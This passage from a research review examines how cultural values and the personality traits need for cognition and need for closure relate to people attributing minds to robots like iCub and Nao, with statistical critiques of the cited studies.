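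Ikari and colleagues' manuscript *Influence of Religion-Related Values on Moral Care for Robots* (2023), a survey of 3,781 Americans and Japanese, is the closest outside support for the framework's cultural claim. Americans with more human-centred values showed less moral care for robots, while Japanese with more animist values showed more. This fits the idea that the human standard matters more in the West. But moral care concerns how people think others should treat robots, and someone can object to kicking a robot without thinking it has a mind.

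Roselli, Lapomarda and colleagues (2026), in *Culture and anthropomorphism towards robots in middle school students*, dropped nationality and measured personal values within one country. They tested 85 Italian students aged 11 to 14. One measure was an implicit association test, in which students sorted silhouettes and words as fast as they could with two keys. In one round, robots shared a key with words for non-human qualities, and in another they shared it with words for human ones. The score was the difference between a student's average times in the two rounds, divided by the standard deviation of the times:

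score = (time when robots share a key with human words − time when they share it with non-human words) / standard deviation

A higher score means that the student associates robots less with human qualities. In the 72 students with usable data, those who valued order and conformity associated robots more with human qualities (b = −0.19, p = 0.01), and those who valued personal success associated them less (b = 0.10, p = 0.04). The first result surprised the researchers, who had expected students who preferred novelty to anthropomorphize more. They had also expected collectivism to matter, but it had no significant effect (p = 0.89). With six values in the model, some could look significant by chance. The strictest common correction would lower the threshold from 0.05 to about 0.008, and neither result would meet it. The problem of word meaning also applies to this test, since its words came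 from the Italian version of the Godspeed questionnaire.

The students also played a ball game in person with an experimenter and Nao, a small humanoid robot. The 74 students analysed made 51 percent of their throws to the robot. More collectivist students threw to it slightly more often, with the odds rising by 10 percent for each point on the scale (p = 0.04), equivalent to a change from 50 percent of throws to about 52 percent. Marchesi and colleagues had found a similar link in their online game, among adults of both nationalities.

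Anthropomorphism probably doesn't explain this link, though. The students also filled in a questionnaire about whether robots have qualities such as intentions and emotions. Those who scored higher on it also associated robots more with human qualities in the sorting test (r = −0.32), but they were not significantly more likely to throw the ball to Nao (r = 0.17, p = 0.18). Roselli and colleagues conclude that the game measures willingness to include a robot. They cite the 2022 paper but do not test its framework. They also say it shows that Westerners are more likely than East Asians to see a robot as human-like, but the paper did not make that comparison.

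### Do people mean what they answer?

In 2025 Edoardo Datteri, who worked on both the review and the school study, described a difficulty that arises even when everyone shares a language and a culture. Researchers often say that people can attribute mental states to a robot without taking a position on whether those states are real. The standard example is a 1944 experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, in which people described moving geometric shapes as having beliefs and desires, presumably without thinking that the shapes had minds.

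Datteri proposes that attributing a mental state is a matter of belief, so that John attributes a desire to a robot if and only if he believes that the robot has that desire. Attribution can't consist of saying a sentence or ticking a box, because a person can silently think that a robot is angry, or say so without meaning it. But if John believes that the robot has a desire, he already believes that the desire is real, so it is unclear how anyone could attribute a mental state, on this definition, without believing that it is real.

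Datteri acknowledges that the conclusion depends on how attribution is defined. If it instead means treating a robot as if it had a mind, no commitment follows. Datteri also allows that people can talk about a robot's beliefs and desires purely as a tool for prediction, which is close to Dennett's intentional stance. He doesn't count this as attribution, so the disagreement is partly about what that word means.

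A high questionnaire rating doesn't always mean that someone attributes a mental state to the robot. Four people might all give a high rating to "iCub is interested in these objects". One believes that iCub is interested. Another means that it is interested within the story the pictures tell, as a cartoon character might be. A third uses "interested" as shorthand for something the software is doing, and a fourth finds it a handy way to predict what iCub will do next. Only the first attributes a mental state in Datteri's sense, but people doing the Instance Task rate how accurately the sentence describes the scene, so all four can honestly rate it highly. The items in the Mind Attribution Scale are more directly about what the robot is capable of, though people can answer those loosely too.

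If people in one country more often answer as if they were playing along with a story, their average score will be higher even if no more of them believe that robots have minds. An invariance test could miss this, because they may answer every item that way. Researchers could ask respondents afterwards whether they meant their answers literally. Lapomarda and colleagues recommend interviews for studying how culture affects the minds people see in robots, because standardized questionnaires are likely to miss such subtleties.

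## How do the need for cognition and the need for closure affect what people attribute to robots?

People who share a language and a culture still disagree about whether a robot thinks, and personality may be part of the reason. Spatola and Wykowska have studied two traits, the need for cognition and the need for closure. The need for cognition is the tendency to engage in and enjoy effortful thinking. The need for closure is a desire for order, predictability and firm answers, and a dislike of ambiguity. In theory, people high in need for cognition should see less of a mind in robots, and people high in need for closure should see more. In the studies so far, people high in either trait generally saw more, so the prediction about need for cognition seems to be wrong.

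### The traits and the predictions

John Cacioppo and Richard Petty defined the need for cognition in 1982 as the pleasure people take in the effort of processing complex information. In the short questionnaire that Spatola and his colleagues use, people rate from 1 to 7 how much they agree with statements such as "I would prefer complex to simple problems". Three more statements measure aversion to cognition, such as "Learning new ways to think doesn't excite me very much".

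The concept of a need for closure comes from Arie Kruglanski and Donna Webster, who divided it into five facets. People who need order agree that they enjoy "a clear and structured mode of life", and people who need predictability dislike unpredictable situations. Those with a need for decisiveness feel relieved once they have made a decision. People who are uncomfortable with ambiguity dislike uncertain situations, and close-minded people form a view without consulting many opinions.

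The predictions come from *On seeing human*, in which Epley and colleagues argued that people understand unfamiliar things through their knowledge of humans unless they have better knowledge. When iCub turns its head toward a toy, "it wants the toy" comes to mind at once, while "its camera is tracking a coloured object" takes more work. Someone who enjoys that work should reach the mechanical explanation more often, while someone who wants a quick, firm answer should stop at "it wants the toy".

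Spatola and Wykowska tested these ideas in *The personality of anthropomorphism* (2021), using pictures of various robots. They found that both traits predict people's attitudes toward robots, and that the traits affect what people attribute to robots partly by changing these attitudes. The size of the effects depends on how human-like the robot is. Still, a person's general tendency to anthropomorphize predicted their attributions better than the robot's design did.

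### The opposite of the prediction

The clearest evidence against the theory comes from the study that validated the Instance Task, in which people judge mentalistic and mechanistic descriptions of iCub. In their introduction, Spatola and colleagues predicted that people who engage more in effortful thinking would take the intentional stance less, but among their 353 French-speaking participants, those people took it more.

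Participants also rated a picture of iCub on the Human-Robot Interaction Evaluation Scale (HRIES). The scale has sixteen items, four each for sociability ("warm"), agency ("self-reliant"), animacy ("alive") and disturbance ("creepy"). The table shows how each trait correlates with the Instance Task and with agency, the HRIES dimension closest to intention.

| Trait or facet | Mentalistic descriptions, iCub with a person | Mentalistic descriptions, iCub alone | Agency |
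|---|---|---|---|
| Need for cognition | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| Aversion to cognition | −0.19 | −0.19 | −0.06 |
| Need for order | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| Need for predictability | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Need for decisiveness | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| Discomfort with ambiguity | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| Close-mindedness | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

All of these correlations are small, and all except the one between aversion to cognition and agency are statistically significant. A correlation of 0.22 means that need for cognition accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in scores. But with 353 people, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.12 to 0.32, so the true correlation in this population is very unlikely to be below zero.

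It is unclear what Spatola and colleagues expected. In the introduction they predict that people with a high need for cognition will adopt the intentional stance less, but in the results they write that the correlations supported the hypothesis that such people adopt it more. They also cite *The personality of anthropomorphism* both in support of the prediction and as an earlier result that agrees with the opposite finding.

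The reversal could be an artefact if some people agree with whatever a questionnaire asks. The aversion scale provides a check, because a habit of agreeing would raise its correlations along with those of the need for cognition, whereas a real effect of the trait would move the two in opposite directions. For the Instance Task, the correlations are nearly equal and opposite (0.22 and −0.19 when iCub has company), which suggests a real effect. This makes sense, because the mentalistic description was on the left of the slider for half the scenes and on the right for the other half, so a habit of agreeing would not favour either description.

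The correlation of 0.45 with agency is less trustworthy, because aversion to cognition correlates with agency at only −0.06. If the two scales are exact opposites, half the difference between the correlations (about 0.26) reflects the trait, and half their sum (about 0.20) reflects a habit of agreeing with questionnaire items. The same habit may have inflated the closure facets' correlations with agency, but those facets have no opposite scale to check against.

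### Types of anthropomorphizer

Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska returned to personality in two experiments published in late 2022. They wanted to know whether people fall into types, or "phenotypes", according to how much they anthropomorphize and whether they find the robot disturbing. Combining the two would give four types.

In the first experiment, 95 people completed a questionnaire measuring two aspects of each of the "Big Five" personality traits, then rated a picture of iCub on the HRIES. A clustering program sorted people with similar ratings into three groups instead of four. The largest group, with 45 people, saw little agency in iCub. Another 31 people saw agency but not much animacy, and the remaining 19 saw both and found iCub more disturbing.

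For each extra point people scored on orderliness, they rated iCub on average 0.59 points higher on agency (p = 0.041), 0.64 higher on sociability (p = 0.018) and 0.48 higher on animacy (p = 0.039). With ten aspects of personality and four ratings, there were forty possible links, and about two should reach p < 0.05 by chance, so these results are suggestive at best. The researchers then examined the needs for cognition and closure because earlier work had linked both to orderliness.

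The second experiment had 509 participants, and this time the program found four groups. The table gives the researchers' labels and each group's average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Researchers' label | People | Agency | Sociability | Animacy | Disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low anthropomorphism, positive appraisal | 91 | 3.37 | 2.23 | 2.10 | 3.79 |
| Low anthropomorphism, negative appraisal | 149 | 3.28 | 3.23 | 2.74 | 6.34 |
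| High anthropomorphism, positive appraisal | 150 | 4.77 | 4.04 | 3.62 | 4.80 |
| High anthropomorphism, negative appraisal | 119 | 5.17 | 5.47 | 4.38 | 6.52 |

(The published table has 6.47 for the last group's sociability, but only 5.47 fits the overall average of 3.82.)

The words "positive" and "negative" are probably the wrong way round. On average, the two "negative" groups find iCub about 2.1 points more disturbing than the "positive" groups, but the statistical tests give a difference of the same size with the opposite sign. The table most likely shows reversed scores, where a high number means "not disturbing". The printed average for disturbance is 5.47, compared with 3.28 for the same robot in the first experiment. Reversing the scale gives a more plausible 2.53. The people who found iCub warmest would also be unlikely to find it the most disturbing, since sociability and disturbance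 were negatively correlated in the Instance Task study (r = −0.32).

The researchers also divided participants into high and low groups on each trait. People high in need for cognition attributed more agency (F = 4.24, p = 0.040) and less disturbance (F = 6.04, p = 0.014) to iCub, and people high in need for closure attributed more agency (F = 4.56, p = 0.033). For each trait, the high and low groups' agency ratings differed by about 0.15 points on the seven-point scale. Partial eta squared, the share of the otherwise unexplained variation that a predictor accounts for, was only about 0.01 in each case.

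These figures may understate how much the traits matter. The analysis also included the four groups as a predictor, and the program had formed those groups from the same ratings the analysis was meant to explain. The groups therefore already accounted for most of the differences in agency, which left little for the traits to explain. That may be why need for cognition looks so much weaker here than in the Instance Task study. On the other hand, none of the three results would remain significant after a strict correction for testing two traits against four ratings.

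The effect of need for closure differed between the groups and appeared mainly among the 91 people in the first row of the table. According to the researchers, those high in need for closure attributed less agency and sociability to iCub, and more disturbance, than those low in it. The direction of this effect is doubtful, and if correct it would be an exception to the theory. The difference in agency within this group was about half a point. If it was negative, the other three groups would need positive differences averaging nearly 0.4 points to produce the overall increase of 0.15, and we would expect an effect that large to show up in at least one of them. If it was positive, the other groups would need almost no difference, which fits the statement that the effect was mainly in this group. The researchers also suggest in their discussion that need for closure may trigger anthropomorphism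 in people who don't usually anthropomorphize.

### Why enjoying thought might not reduce anthropomorphism

Spatola and colleagues' explanation is that people high in either trait want to feel in control of their surroundings, and that treating a robot as having goals makes it easier to understand and predict. Epley and colleagues call this motive effectance. *Making meaning by seeing human*, a later chapter by one of Epley's co-authors, traces it to the psychologist Robert White, who in 1959 described a desire to deal effectively with one's environment through control, predictability and understanding.

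This moves need for cognition from one part of the theory to another. In the original prediction, people who enjoy thinking correct their first impression. In the new explanation, they use the human-like account because they want to understand the robot. Both ideas are plausible, but a theory that allows both can explain any result after the fact. It can make a prediction only if it specifies when each idea applies.

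The effect of need for cognition may depend on what people know about robots. People who think harder can replace "it wants the toy" with a mechanical explanation only if they have one available, and most people know little about how iCub works. Need for cognition might therefore reduce anthropomorphism among robotics engineers and increase it among everyone else. In the phenotype study, participants reported how much they knew about robots, but the researchers only controlled for the answers. They didn't test whether need for cognition works differently in people who know more. Spatola and Chaminade found that mental load increases anthropomorphism, which suggests that correcting an impression takes effort, but this doesn't show that people who like mental effort will use it to correct their impressions.

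People who enjoy complex problems may also be more interested in robots. PsyPost's *Social connectedness amplifies the tendency to attribute human traits to robots* (2023) describes an experiment in which researchers increased some participants' interest in social interaction with robots, and those participants attributed more human properties to robots. Because the researchers changed people's interest instead of just measuring it, this is better evidence of cause than a correlation. But wanting to socialize with a robot is different from being curious about how it works, and none of the participants met a real robot.

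*The personality of anthropomorphism* suggests that attitudes could connect interest with attribution. This indirect effect could outweigh a direct effect in the opposite direction. Suppose, using invented figures, that need for cognition directly reduces attributions by 0.10, as the original theory predicts. If it also makes attitudes 0.5 points more favourable, and each point adds 0.5 to attributions, the indirect effect is +0.25 and the total effect is +0.15. The original theory could then be right about the direct effect even though the overall correlation is positive.

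There is some evidence for each link. In a second sample of 135 people, Spatola and colleagues found that those with more negative attitudes toward robots generally took the intentional stance less. In the phenotype study, people high in need for cognition found iCub less disturbing. But need for cognition was unrelated to disturbance in the Instance Task study (r = −0.03), so its link to attitudes is uncertain.

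Negative attitudes toward robots might offset the effect of the need for closure. In *Cognitive impairment and danger to humanity, or personal assistant and learning tool*, a study of opinions about ChatGPT, Jovančević, Cvetković and colleagues (2026) cite earlier research in which people who were uncomfortable with ambiguity had more negative attitudes toward robots. Such people may explain robots in human terms because it is quick, but also see less of a mind in them because they dislike them. A small positive correlation between the need for closure and anthropomorphism could therefore be the result of two larger effects that mostly cancel out.

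The wording of the Instance Task may also contribute. For one scene, the mechanistic description is that iCub was unbalanced for a moment, and the mentalistic one is that it was trying to cheat by looking at an opponent's cards. People who enjoy thinking may prefer the mentalistic description because it is a better story and explains more of the picture, even if they don't believe that iCub can cheat. But this can't explain why the same people rated iCub higher on agency, because those ratings didn't involve choosing between descriptions.

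A person can enjoy analysis and also trust intuition. The consumer study *Individual difference factors related to anthropomorphic tendency* linked a general tendency to anthropomorphize with experiential thinking, which relies on intuition and feeling. It also found the tendency stronger in conscientious people, which agrees with the result for orderliness. If intuitive thinking produces human-like explanations, researchers should measure it directly instead of inferring it from a low need for cognition.

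### Pictures and real robots

Pictures are a poor way to test the effect of the need for closure in particular, because Epley and colleagues' theory ties anthropomorphism to unpredictable behaviour, and iCub does nothing unexpected in a photograph. A better experiment would have people interact with a robot that behaves either predictably or unpredictably, to test whether the need for closure has a larger effect when the robot is unpredictable.

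Research on live encounters has not filled this gap. In *Influence of User Personality Traits and Attitudes on Interactions With Social Robots*, Kabacińska, Dosso and colleagues (2025) reviewed 56 studies in which people dealt directly with a robot, based on a November 2020 search. They list no measure of need for cognition or need for closure. The closest is a questionnaire on the desire for control, which Gaudiello and colleagues used in a study of 56 people's trust in the robot iCub.

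The evidence is mixed even for extraversion, the trait researchers have examined most often. Two of the reviewed studies found that extraverts anthropomorphized robots more, and another found evidence against this. In one study, more conscientious people liked a sociable robot less. This is hard to reconcile with orderly people attributing more warmth to a picture of iCub, since orderliness is part of conscientiousness.

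Kabacińska and colleagues rated 35 of the 56 studies as low in quality, partly because they were small. The studies had 46 participants on average. A researcher needs about 160 for an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.22, and only one of the reviewed studies was that large. If the traits matter as little in live encounters as they do in the Instance Task, a typical study would probably miss their effect.

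### Where personality would fit in the framework

The integrative framework has no place for personality traits, although Spatola and colleagues allow that their list of individual tendencies may be incomplete. The needs for cognition and closure don't belong on that list as they stand, because they concern how people think about everything, whereas mentalization and humanization concern how people interpret a robot. It would be more natural to put the traits beside animism, as another influence on the tendencies:

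mentalization = *a* × animism + *p* × need for cognition + *q* × need for closure + error

The Instance Task results support this to some extent, since the framework uses the same task to measure mentalization. But mentalization can't be the only route from the traits to the attributions. A rough calculation from the published correlations suggests that only about 0.10 of the 0.45 correlation between need for cognition and agency runs through the Instance Task. Some of the rest probably comes from a habit of agreeing with questionnaire statements. The remainder could run through attitudes, which the framework also leaves out, or through humanization, which the Instance Task study didn't measure. The traits might also moderate the framework's other paths. For example, if two people place iCub near "human", the one with a high need for closure might immediately attribute feelings to it, while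 the one more comfortable with ambiguity might remain undecided. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would have to measure the traits, attitudes, animism and all three tendencies in the same people.
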